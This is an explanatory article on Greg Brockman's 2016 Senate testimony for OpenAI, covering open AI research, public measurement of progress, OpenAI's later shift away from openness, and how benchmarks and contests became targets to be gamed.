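# Greg Brockman's 2016 Senate testimony on artificial intelligence

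## The hearing and OpenAI in 2016

On 30 November 2016 Greg Brockman, co-founder and chief technology officer of OpenAI, testified before a subcommittee of the United States Senate. The hearing, "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence", was an early attempt by Congress to learn what AI could do and what government should do about it. Brockman asked for open basic research, public measurement of progress in AI, and early coordination between industry and government on safety. OpenAI was then a non-profit about a year old. The testimony is of interest today mostly because OpenAI has since become one of the leading developers of AI.

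### The session and its witnesses

The Subcommittee on Space, Science, and Competitiveness met on a Wednesday afternoon in the Russell Senate Office Building. It belongs to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, was its chairman, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, was ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016) described the purpose as a "broad overview" of the field, including policy questions and the consequences for business, and mentioned no bill.

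It did mention *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report published seven weeks earlier, on 12 October, by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's summary, the report covered AI's opportunities, including ways to use it for social good and to improve how government runs, and made 23 policy recommendations. A companion plan set priorities for federally funded research and development.

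Brockman drew on both documents. In *Statement of Greg Brockman*, the text he submitted to the subcommittee, he endorsed three of OSTP's recommendations: that government watch the advance of specific AI technologies and work with industry to measure it, that an interagency subcommittee on machine learning meet with companies to follow progress, and that the federal workforce include diverse perspectives on AI. He took his figure for the government's unclassified spending on AI-related technology in 2015, about $1.1 billion, from the companion plan. Much of what he asked for was therefore already the executive branch's own advice. But Donald Trump had won the presidential election three weeks before the hearing, and the administration behind the report had less than two months left in office.

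Four witnesses appeared, none of them representing workers or consumers. Eric Horvitz directed Microsoft's research lab in Redmond and was interim co-chair of the Partnership on AI, a new non-profit group concerned with responsible research. The committee's announcement listed the Partnership first, but *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2016) gave the Microsoft post as his title. Andrew Moore was dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University and a former Google vice president responsible for machine learning (Moore, 2016, *Testimony Submitted to the U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation*). Steve Chien led the artificial intelligence group at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and Brockman spoke for OpenAI.

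Moore worried most about a shortage of trained people and wanted a million high-school students prepared to join the industry, according to the Computing Research Association's same-day account, *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”*. Horvitz asked for systems that complement human abilities and can explain their recommendations to the people who use them. Chien said that exploring the solar system needs AI but offers "no clear financial motive" to develop it, according to *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016), a report by the technology news site The Register. All four agreed that the federal government should spend more on AI research. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence for that spending than it seems, because Carnegie Mellon and the NASA laboratory both depend on federal research money.

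The committee had also announced a fifth witness, Andrew Futreal, who chaired the department of genomic medicine at the University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center. He submitted written testimony, *Testimony of Dr. Andy Futreal* (2016), arguing that data was perhaps the biggest obstacle to AI in medicine, because hospitals kept patient records in incompatible systems that existed mainly for billing. Cruz's office still named him among five invited witnesses in its press release about the session, but CRA and Route Fifty, a news site for state and local government, list only four people as appearing. None of these accounts explains his absence.

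### The claim to be first

In his opening remarks, Sen. Ted Cruz called the session "the first congressional hearing on artificial intelligence". His office's press release, *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, includes those remarks but also describes the hearing more narrowly as the first "focused solely on" AI. Some coverage was more cautious. Route Fifty wrote that the hearing "was billed as" the first, and CRA wrote that Cruz "thought" it was. The Register made the narrower claim that it was the first Senate hearing on the subject.

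The broad version of Cruz's claim is hard to defend, because Congress had heard testimony about AI six months earlier. On 25 May 2016 the Joint Economic Committee, which draws its members from both chambers, held a hearing on robots and automation. In the printed record, *The Transformative Impact of Robots and Automation* (Joint Economic Committee, 2016), the MIT researcher Andrew McAfee names AI, deep learning and machine learning among the forces that would continue to reshape American work. Another witness, Adam Keiper, edited *The New Atlantis*, a journal on science and society. In the same record, Keiper (2016) asked who should pay when a self-driving car injures someone and whether a machine could ever qualify for legal personhood. One of his three scenarios for the coming decades included the rise of dangerous "superintelligences" and the possible extinction of humanity.

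Peters attended that hearing and spoke about automated cars. Cruz sat on the same committee, but the record does not list him among the senators present, so he may not have had the hearing in mind.

A House subcommittee also held a hearing on advanced robotics on 14 September 2016, recorded in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The Disrupter Series* (2016). In May 2016, Keiper reminded his listeners that a subcommittee of the Joint Economic Committee's forerunner had spent two weeks on automation in October 1955, with witnesses mostly from industry and labour. He thought many of the worries and proposed remedies of 2016 would have sounded familiar to the participants in 1955.

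AI was only part of the subject at each of these hearings, so they do not contradict the narrower claim that the 2016 hearing was the first devoted to AI. That claim is probably accurate, but only a search through several decades of committee records could prove it.

### Cruz's framing

Cruz presented AI as an economic opportunity that the United States might lose to other countries. He compared it to the Industrial Revolution, Henry Ford's assembly line, aviation and the Internet. He cited a prediction by the consultancy Accenture that AI could double annual economic growth rates by 2035 and raise labour productivity by up to 40 percent, and a forecast by the market research firm Forrester that investment in AI would grow by more than 300 percent in 2017. He called the United States "the preeminent leader in developing artificial intelligence" but said "that could soon change." Ceding that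 lead to "China, Russia and other foreign governments", he said, would put the country at a technological disadvantage and could affect national security.

Cruz offered thin evidence for this. His evidence about China was a *Wall Street Journal* passage on Internet companies that wanted to compete head-to-head with American ones in AI, and he gave no evidence about Russia. His examples of recent breakthroughs were IBM's Deep Blue, which had beaten the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and IBM's Watson, which had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Brockman dated the current boom to 2012, when a neural network, a program that learns from examples, won an image-recognition contest that Cruz did not mention. Cruz spent one sentence on privacy and discussed the effect on workplaces only as a source of new opportunities.

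Still, CRA reported that other senators echoed the framing and that the panel agreed the country must not give up its lead. The Hill's *Overnight Tech* quoted Moore telling the subcommittee that China and India were "pumping out major scientists". *US lead on AI will shrink without more funding and education* (2016), from the technology site Engadget, called the bipartisan support the hearing's "only pleasant surprise". Peters raised road safety as another benefit. He noted that about 35,000 people a year were dying on American roads and that human error caused 94 percent of the deaths, so even the current experiments with self-driving cars might reduce the toll. The senators did ask about danger, and Cruz brought up Skynet, the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films, but they seemed more interested in removing barriers to the technology.

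Brockman agreed that leadership mattered and gave more specific support for this view than the chairman had. He wrote that the United States had "a lead, but hardly a monopoly". Chinese teams had won the top categories of a Stanford-led image-recognition competition that year. South Korea had announced a billion-dollar AI fund, and Canada, where some of the technology behind the boom originated, had announced new investment. South Korea and Canada are American allies, so these examples did not fit well with the idea of a contest against hostile governments. Brockman did not mention Russia, and his remedy was to keep research open.

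### OpenAI then and now

Brockman introduced OpenAI to the senators as a "non-profit AI research company". Its mission, he said, was to "build safe, advanced AI technology" and to ensure that everyone shared in the benefits. Its co-chairs were Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX. Musk had compared building AI to "summoning the demon", a line that Cruz quoted to the panel.

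OpenAI's business in 2016 was research, and Brockman mentioned no OpenAI product in his written statement. His one example of its work was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper in which OpenAI and researchers from Stanford, Berkeley and Google laid out a programme for safety research. He also mentioned Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had been on the team that won the 2012 image-recognition contest, and Pieter Abbeel, a researcher who divided his time between OpenAI and the University of California at Berkeley. OpenAI comes across as a small institution close to the universities, though Brockman also described it as a peer of the industrial laboratories.

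OpenAI set up a for-profit business in 2019, according to its *Built to benefit everyone*. That business is now OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a company committed to a stated public purpose as well as to making money. The original non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company. OpenAI says that both have the same mission and that this mission has not changed since 2015.

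But the wording has changed. The mission is now to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence in 2018 as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Brockman's 2016 version referred to building "advanced AI", with no such threshold, and included the word "safe". The two versions are compatible, and the difference may not matter much. The change in OpenAI's legal form matters more, because in 2016 Brockman could speak about the habits of commercial laboratories as someone who did not work for one.

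### The written statement and the spoken one

Brockman's written statement survives in full. His spoken testimony and answers to questions are in the hearing transcript, which the Government Publishing Office printed as the Senate Commerce Committee's *The dawn of artificial intelligence* (2017). This account relies on the written statement for Brockman's argument and on journalists and CRA for his spoken words, rather than on the transcript.

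Brockman's written statement and his reported spoken remarks are similar where they overlap. In the statement, he says that publication lets laboratories "pool their resources to create faster breakthroughs", and The Register quotes him telling the senators that it lets companies "pool resources to make faster breakthroughs". Probably he was speaking from his text or the reporter tidied the quotation. But some of the more memorable lines appear only in press reports. CRA reports that he compared the state of AI to electronics at "vacuum-tube level", before the integrated circuit, and Route Fifty quotes him saying of basic research that "we cannot do too much of it". CRA is not neutral on research funding, since it represents computing researchers, and Moore sat on its government affairs committee.

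Brockman's short written statement had three headings, each with recommendations to government. Under the first, he proposed that companies compete on applications while cooperating on open, basic research, and he asked for more research funding, more academics trained in AI and a wider mix of professions in the field. Under the second, he called for public measurement and contests so that officials and the public could tell real progress from hype. He said government should run or support competitions that resemble the real world, and should monitor and forecast the field as a whole. Under the third, he called for industry and government to start coordinating early on safety, security and ethics. His one recommendation there was a regular dialogue in which officials would tell laboratories what they needed to know.

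## Open research and competition on products

Brockman's first recommendation to the senators was to "compete on applications, but cooperate on open, basic research". An application is something a company sells or uses in its own business, such as a warehouse robot or a tool for medical diagnosis. Basic research produces what Brockman called "the essential AI building blocks", general methods that engineers can use in many products. A company that took his advice would publish a new way of training neural networks but keep private the code, data and engineering behind its products.

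### Why a company would publish

Brockman explained why AI companies would publish discoveries that companies usually keep to themselves. Laboratories that publish can build on one another's results, he wrote, so all of them make breakthroughs faster. Publishing also attracts the best scientists, most of whom care more about advancing society than about personal gain. The company loses little by publishing, because the inventor of a method is usually the first to deploy it and already has "the right in-house infrastructure and expertise". He wrote that the United States also benefited, because openness had drawn the world's AI research towards it.

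His example was DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. DeepMind built a program that learned to play Atari video games by trial and error, using only the screen image and the score. It published papers explaining the method, which anyone could then use. Google applied techniques from this work to make its data centres more efficient. Other companies could not test the method on those data centres, and DeepMind kept the details of the project private.

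The example shows clearly how Brockman separated open research from competition on products. It is weaker evidence that publishing does little harm to the publisher, because Google faced unusually little risk in doing so. A small laboratory that published a good idea but had no data centres might well see Google use it first.

In January 2018, 14 months after the hearing, a correspondent whose name OpenAI later blacked out raised this objection in an email to Elon Musk. The correspondent argued that computing power, data and infrastructure drove progress in AI more than new algorithms did, and that a large company could copy a published advance almost immediately and use it at scale. If OpenAI could not compete seriously with Google, the correspondent wrote, doing research in the open might therefore be helping Google "for free". Musk forwarded the email to Brockman and Ilya Sutskever within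 hours and called its author "exactly right", according to a transcription of OpenAI's released emails by the GitHub user sdan (2024). Musk was mainly endorsing the correspondent's proposed remedy, which was to attach OpenAI to Tesla.

The best-known case of a rival profiting from published work is OpenAI's use of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. Google researchers published it in 2017, and Google used it in its translation and search services. OpenAI built its GPT models on it and released ChatGPT in 2022, months before Google offered the public anything comparable. This fits Brockman's claim that publication speeds up the whole field, but it fits badly with his claim that the inventor loses little.

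### Were the laboratories "publishing everything"?

Brockman wrote that "the industry labs are publishing everything they discover". The Register disagreed in its report on the hearing. It noted that Google and Facebook often published their research, but that Apple had published no papers and that no papers explained how IBM's Watson or Microsoft's voice assistant Cortana worked.

Watson and Cortana are poor counterexamples because they were products, and Brockman said that companies withheld the details of their products. Apple is a better counterexample. Brockman had named only Facebook, Google and Microsoft as companies doing basic research, so he may not have been thinking of Apple, but "everything" was still an overstatement. He also could not have checked the claim, since outsiders cannot see what a laboratory chooses not to publish. A week after the hearing, Apple's director of AI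 research announced that the company's researchers would start publishing. This supports Brockman's case a little, because Apple was competing for the same scientists as the laboratories that already published.

Brockman cited the Chinese victories in the 2016 image-recognition contest to warn that the American lead was not a monopoly. He did not connect them with openness, but the team that won the classification task, from a research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security, built its entry from network designs such as Inception and ResNet, which researchers at Google and Microsoft had published. The win therefore supports the idea that publishing pools effort across the field, but it also suggests that a country whose companies publish should expect others to catch up. Not all of the ideas came from America, however, since the ResNet researchers worked at Microsoft's laboratory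 in Beijing.

Brockman believed openness still favoured the United States overall. He credited it with attracting many of the Canadian scientists who had helped start the boom and with letting Americans define the field's "culture and values". The Chinese company Baidu had opened laboratories in the United States and begun to publish as well. He offered no evidence that openness had caused any of this, and high salaries, strong universities and plentiful investment could explain much of it.

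### Money and people

Brockman then made three recommendations, all meant to keep the American research community the strongest in the world. The first was to "maintain or increase" federal funding for basic research in AI, with the 2015 figure of $1.1 billion as the baseline. He cited Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, for evidence that the best level of spending on basic research is two to four times the actual level.

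Brockman did not multiply the federal figure by Furman's range, which would have given between $2.2 billion and $4.4 billion a year. The calculation would have been unsound because the estimate, as he reported it, concerned basic research in general, and much of the money for AI came from companies. Engadget reported that he told the senators industry had spent $8 billion on AI over the previous year, compared with the government's $1 billion. His request was far more modest than his evidence might have supported, since the government could have met it without changing anything.

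This request is also in tension with his account of why companies publish. Economists usually justify public funding for research by arguing that a private investor captures only part of the benefit and so invests too little. But Brockman wrote that after a basic advance in AI, new companies and products are created within months, "usually by whoever made the advance". If so, companies already have a strong reason to pay for the research themselves.

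Brockman's better argument, in the same paragraph, was that academics need the freedom to pursue ideas that go against the consensus or may come to nothing. Google and Microsoft were relying on technologies that had originated with "a small group of maverick academics", whom a company might not have funded for long. His spoken comparison of AI to electronics at "vacuum-tube level", which CRA reported, supports the same point, because if the field still lacked its equivalent of the integrated circuit, nobody could say which unpopular idea would supply it. He also told the senators that government should keep funding universities so that a few large companies did not keep the knowledge to themselves.

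His second recommendation was to train more AI academics. He suggested that the National Science Foundation, which funds much American university research, consider allowing more competitive salaries on its grants. He wrote that industry's demand for trained people was "insatiable", but he described the movement of people between universities and companies as healthy. Pieter Abbeel was at both OpenAI and Berkeley, and Fei-Fei Li was "spending time at both Stanford and Google". Brockman cited Andrew Moore's observation that 10 to 20 percent of the staff Moore hired at Carnegie Mellon would take leave to work in industry or found a start-up.

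Moore was much more worried. Under the heading "Winning the Talent War", he wrote that a graduate with expert training in AI added $5 million to $10 million to a company's bottom line, and that employers around the world were fighting "crazy bidding wars" over them. Universities could not easily match the pay, and research grants were getting harder to win. At the hearing he mentioned pay packages of two to three million dollars for academics who left for industry, while colleagues of his who were using AI to build better prosthetic hands struggled to find funding. Professors train the next generation of experts, so he feared that losing them would eventually leave companies short of experts too. He proposed multi-year "star grants" for the top 100 researchers, a more specific remedy than Brockman's, and more fellowships for graduate students.

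Brockman and Moore were describing the same group of researchers. Brockman saw Li as spending time in both academia and industry, while The Register reported that Google had "snared" her from academia. Li returned to Stanford in 2018, which fits Brockman's account, though she was famous enough to have her choice of posts. The bidding wars Moore described do not necessarily contradict Brockman's view of what motivates scientists, because a researcher with several large offers can still prefer the employer that allows publication.

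Brockman's third recommendation was to bring other professions into AI. He wrote that most people in the field had degrees in computer science, mathematics or neuroscience, and that most were men. He wanted government to offer more interdisciplinary grants so that experts in law, agriculture or philosophy could work with AI researchers. He also supported the White House's Computer Science for All initiative.

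### The danger of openness

Brockman went further on openness in his spoken remarks than in his written statement, where he wrote only of publishing research. Engadget reported that he favoured making more AI systems open source and opening datasets for anyone to use. According to The Register, he also told the senators, "The biggest risk is that we lose the openness we have."

One objection to open research is that criminals and hostile governments can read papers too. Moore raised this at the hearing, saying that AI was "available to the bad guys too", but he concluded that the United States should lead the field and did not call for secrecy. One reply is that publication also lets other scientists examine and criticise bad work. The Register gave the example of a paper by Chinese researchers who claimed that a machine could identify criminals from their faces.

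That reply works better for papers than for finished systems. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot take them back. According to *Open-weight models*, a page where the research group Epoch AI tracks such systems, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, using security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the same model was as good at hacking as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. Defenders with access to closed models therefore get some time to find and repair weaknesses first, though half a year is not long for organisations that are slow to install updates.

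Brockman's written argument for sharing methods can withstand this objection, because someone who reads a paper still needs the data, hardware and skill to build the system. The objection is stronger against his spoken argument for open-source systems.

### The founders' email of January 2016

Brockman already knew of a more worrying version of the objection. On 2 January 2016, nearly 11 months before the hearing, Musk forwarded him, Sutskever and Sam Altman a message from a critic who thought that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk to the world. The message included a link to a blog post on the question.

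Sutskever replied in under an hour and summarised the blog post's argument. It concerned a hard takeoff, in which AI improves very suddenly once it reaches a certain level. If that happened, and safe AI were harder to build than unsafe AI, an unscrupulous person with enough hardware could build the unsafe kind if OpenAI had made everything open, and nobody would have time to respond. Sutskever did not dispute this, and wrote that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He explained that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI after someone had built it, "but it's totally OK to not share the science".

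After Musk sued the company, OpenAI (2024) published these lines in a post called *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, which Brockman co-wrote, to show that Musk had accepted the idea. Musk had answered "Yup", and Fortune (2024) drew the same conclusion from the emails. The main text of the post ends the quotation with an ellipsis, but in sdan's transcription Sutskever adds in brackets that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". His reason matches Brockman's later argument that publication attracts top scientists, but he presented the policy as temporary.

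Both the transcription of the email and the version that came out later in the lawsuit list Brockman as a recipient, alongside Musk and Altman. He held a similar view. In March 2016 he sent Musk a draft answer for a fact-checker at *Wired*, saying that giving research away was the best approach in the short term but might not remain so, for instance if a technology looked dangerous.

The testimony was not false. In November 2016 OpenAI was publishing its research, and Sutskever supported doing so for the time being in his email. But in his written statement Brockman put no time limit on openness and mentioned no danger that might end it, and press accounts of his spoken remarks don't mention such a danger either. Senators deciding whether to rely on open research would have wanted to know that OpenAI's founders expected it to become less open as the technology improved.

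### What OpenAI published afterwards

OpenAI made the qualification public in its 2018 Charter, a statement of its principles. It said it published most of its AI research but expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns, while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 over worries about misuse, then released it that November.

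OpenAI withheld much more in its GPT-4 technical report of March 2023. It declined to disclose the model's size, design, hardware, computing power, training method, or how it had assembled the training data, citing safety and "the competitive landscape". Brockman's 2016 distinction between basic research and applications partly justifies this, because GPT-4 was a product and he had always said that companies would keep product details private. But the field also builds on the methods for training large general models. When the product is a general model, basic research is hard to separate from application, so a company can no longer use Brockman's rule to decide what to publish.

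By 2024 OpenAI was describing openness mostly as access. Its post about Musk pointed to a free version of its AI that hundreds of millions of people used, and mentioned open-source contributions only briefly. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) distinguished such releases from open source, which also requires the training data and code so that others can reproduce or study the model. By that standard few developers are fully open. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of 16 notable open releases included the information about training data that the usual definition of open source requires.

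Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI ended without a legal finding on whether the company had broken a promise to be open. His complaint accused OpenAI of breaching a commitment to open-source its language models (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and OpenAI replied that no formal founding agreement existed. At the trial in Oakland in spring 2026, Musk's lawyer argued that OpenAI had abandoned open sourcing after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. It did not reach the underlying allegations, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with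 Elon Musk* (2026).

### Open models and disclosure in 2026

Open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the delay as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched the open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The delay has not shrunk steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it was released in 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it was released in 2025.

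These figures may make the open models look better than they are because, as Raschka noted, companies could have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The estimated gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put it at four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the longer estimate is probably more accurate. Epoch AI put the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its own index.

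The results for Brockman's argument are mixed. The leading American companies now keep many of their methods secret, and competitors still catch up within a year. Secrecy therefore gives them a fairly short lead, which somewhat supports his claim that companies lose little by publishing, although a few months can be worth a great deal to a company selling the best model. His claim that openness would keep AI centred on the United States looks weaker. Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models lists ten from DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Chinese companies made nine of them, and the tenth is gpt-oss.

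OpenAI has recently become more open about how fast it is progressing. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published internal measurements of how well the company's models predict unseen text. The data cover 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The machine-learning writer Raschka called the disclosure "great and rare transparency" in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026).

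Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that competitors would learn more about the company's position from the numbers, but thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. Brockman had wanted laboratories to publish so that breakthroughs would come faster, whereas Pachocki hoped disclosure would give developers a scientific basis for "pacing", or deliberately controlling the speed of AI development. Unlike the Atari papers, the disclosure reports results without explaining how to achieve them. Other developers also cannot score their models on the test text unless OpenAI shares it, because it came from OpenAI's own code.

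## Measuring AI progress

In 2016, Brockman wanted the government to ensure that measurements of AI progress existed and were public. He wrote in his statement that AI research was easy to sensationalise and that advanced AI had "seemed just around the corner for decades". He said good policy needed clear data on which parts of the technology were advancing and how fast, and that a measurable goal would also help researchers choose what to work on. According to CRA, he gave much the same reasons at the hearing. In 2026, OpenAI decided for itself which measurements of its models to publish.

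Brockman told the senators that the field was moving from narrow AI systems, which do one thing very well, to general ones with many abilities. This prediction turned out to be broadly right, but he cited no measurements to support it, so senators in 2016 had no good way to distinguish it from earlier predictions that had failed.

### Four kinds of evidence

Brockman put contests, benchmarks, monitoring and forecasting under one heading, although they provide different information. A contest for self-driving cars, for example, sets a task, a date and usually a prize, and shows a government whether any team can do the task yet. A benchmark is a fixed test, such as finding the pedestrians in a set of photographs, and shows how this year's systems compare with last year's. Monitoring covers the whole field, including how many driverless cars are on the road, who runs them and how often they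 crash, so a regulator can see where there is a problem now. A forecast might estimate when driverless taxis will be common, which would help a labour department plan for the drivers who lose their jobs.

### The DARPA races

Brockman's first example came from driverless vehicle competitions held by DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. He said that in the 2004 race in the Mojave Desert, the best vehicle covered seven miles of a 150-mile course, less than 5 percent. In the 2007 Urban Challenge, six of the 11 teams completed a course in a mock city. These figures are about right, though the 2004 course was closer to 142 miles. They do not show a trend, because one is a distance and the other is a share of teams, and the courses were very different.

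Brockman left out the most useful year, 2005. That October, DARPA repeated the desert race over 132 miles, and all but one of the 23 finalists went farther than the best vehicle of 2004. None of the 15 vehicles finished in 2004, compared with five of 23 in 2005 and six of 11 in 2007. An official who had watched the first race might have concluded that the task was decades away, but vehicles completed it 19 months later.

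The races probably caused some of this progress by giving teams a deadline, a prize that rose from $1 million to $2 million, and a public failure to learn from. They also brought together people who later built the self-driving car industry. Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford's winning team in 2005, started Google's self-driving car project in 2009, and Chris Urmson joined it from the Carnegie Mellon team that won in 2007. But the teams built on earlier work. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon minivan steered itself for about 98 percent of a trip across the United States while people worked the pedals. The seven miles driven in 2004 therefore understated what researchers could already do on ordinary roads.

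The races were a poor guide to when the public would ride in self-driving cars. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a fully driverless taxi service to the general public in October 2020, 13 years after the Urban Challenge.

### ImageNet

Brockman's other example was ImageNet, the image-recognition competition that Fei-Fei Li and her collaborators launched in 2010. He wrote that they had designed it to be too hard for the systems of the day. A program had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and scored a point when the right category was among its five guesses. The best entry was right about 72 percent of the time in 2010 and 74 percent in 2011. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto reached about 85 percent, while the runner-up reached 74 percent.

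*Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2018) gave a House subcommittee the same 85 percent figure and added that accuracy had since risen to around 98 percent, better than people who had tried the task. Clark, then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, did not mention the five guesses. With a single guess, the 2012 network was right only a little over 60 percent of the time. Both figures for that network are accurate, but a legislator would probably draw different conclusions from them, so "clear data" has to include the scoring rule.

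ImageNet contributed to the network's success as well as measuring it. Large neural networks need many examples, and the organisers gave entrants about 1.2 million labelled photographs to train on. Neural networks were also improving elsewhere. A Swiss team's network had outperformed people at recognising German traffic signs in a 2011 contest, and speech researchers were already adopting the technique. The boom would probably have come without ImageNet, perhaps a year or two later. The competition may have mattered most for persuading sceptics, who could not easily dismiss a lead of about 11 percentage points on a test they all used.

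Brockman also wrote that such contests "translate into an economic advantage for industry". Google bought the start-up of the winners, a Canadian university team, in 2013, so an American company did benefit from their work. But it benefited because it could afford to hire them, which is slightly different from Brockman's conclusion.

### Why fixed tests fall short

Brockman thought the usual tests were becoming outdated. Researchers had often scored AI systems on static datasets, whose test items don't change in response to what the system does. A program that mislabels one photograph still gets the same next photograph, but a household robot that drops a glass has to deal with the broken glass, a situation it created and that no static dataset would contain.

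Suppose an assistant gets each step of a job right 95 percent of the time, and one wrong step ruins the job. It will finish a 20-step job only about 36 percent of the time (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). If its accuracy on each step rises to 99 percent, it will finish about 82 percent of the time, so a gain of four points on a fixed test would more than double its success rate on the whole job. This calculation assumes the assistant can't recover from mistakes. Brockman expected general systems to "improvise new solutions when they run into trouble", and an assistant that noticed and repaired its mistakes could do much better than 36 percent. Measuring that ability requires a test that lets the system continue after a mistake.

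This argument is in tension with his praise for ImageNet, a static dataset. Fixed tests are easy to run and repeat, and researchers can use them to compare results from different years. Realistic tests are much harder to run, as OpenAI soon found. Five days after the hearing, it released Universe, a platform for testing AI on games, websites and other ordinary software. It later dropped Universe in favour of Retro, a library limited to video games.

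### Brockman's proposals and Clark's

Brockman wanted the government's realistic competitions to cover robotics, personal assistants and language understanding in particular. He modeled them on DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge of August 2016, in which seven computer systems attacked and repaired software without human help. He wanted officials to monitor the whole field because individual researchers tend to concentrate on one area. He also wanted officials' forecasts to include when important applications would arrive. He did not propose a lead agency or a budget, or list what officials should count.

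Clark, who helped produce the AI Index, a Stanford project that collects data on AI, supplied much of the missing detail. He told the House that even basic information was lacking. Companies kept the performance of their self-driving cars secret, and robotics had no standard environments for testing. There was little information on where governments and businesses were using AI, and little coordinated evaluation of whether it was ready for fields such as health care. The secrecy about cars is a problem for Brockman's main success story. Anyone could count the finishers in DARPA's races, but the companies that took over the technology treated their performance figures as proprietary. California did, however, require companies testing there to report how often a human driver took over.

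Clark suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, might lead the government's measurement of AI. He also raised the idea of reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which had produced more than 700 reports between 1972 and 1995. He wanted more contests, including some on the safety and predictability of AI systems, which Brockman had not asked for. Clark also cautioned lawmakers against relying on witnesses like himself, writing that however well-meaning the panel was, nothing guaranteed a correct view better than "learning about it yourself".

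Brockman's testimony also showed how poor the forecasts were. The World Economic Forum expected AI to destroy about 7 million jobs worldwide by 2020 and create 2 million. The research firm Gartner expected it to destroy 1.8 million and create 2.3 million. They disagreed even about whether the total number of jobs would rise or fall. Better data on where companies were using AI would have helped people check afterwards which forecast was closer, though it might not have settled the question in advance.

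### When scores become targets

Brockman wanted the same contests to measure progress and to steer researchers. These aims can conflict, because once a score brings prizes and investment, people start working to raise the score itself. In 2015 ImageNet's organisers barred a team from Baidu for a year because it had made about 200 submissions in six months, when the rules allowed two a week. The team could see from the results which version of its program did better on the hidden test images, so with enough attempts it could pick one that happened to suit those images.

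In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues at Berkeley built a new ImageNet test by following the original method. Existing programs scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it, but those that had done best on the old test generally did best on the new one. A government could therefore rely on such a test to track whether the field was improving, but not to decide whether a system was accurate enough for a hospital.

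Newer tests can become outdated quickly. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, reported in July that leading models were outpacing hacking benchmarks. For example, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the technology company noze, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39 percent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months.

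Testers can refresh the questions, as in that case, or hide them from developers. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a NIST programme that grades models on exclusive data. Hidden questions are harder to train for, but also harder for outsiders to check for fairness.

Contests also favour tasks that are easy to score, such as driving a car to a finish line, over tasks where judges may disagree, such as giving good advice as a personal assistant. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, came about as close to realistic conditions as a contest can. The 2016 challenge had used a simplified operating system that DARPA built for the purpose. In the new one, seven teams' systems searched widely used open-source software in which the organisers had planted flaws. The systems found 86 percent of the planted flaws, up from 37 percent in the semifinal a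 year earlier, and 18 real ones. But finding and fixing software flaws is unusually easy to score, because a computer can check whether an attack works and whether a repair stops it.

### The American and British evaluators

NIST later became the home of the government's main civilian AI evaluator. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute there, and in June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "AI".

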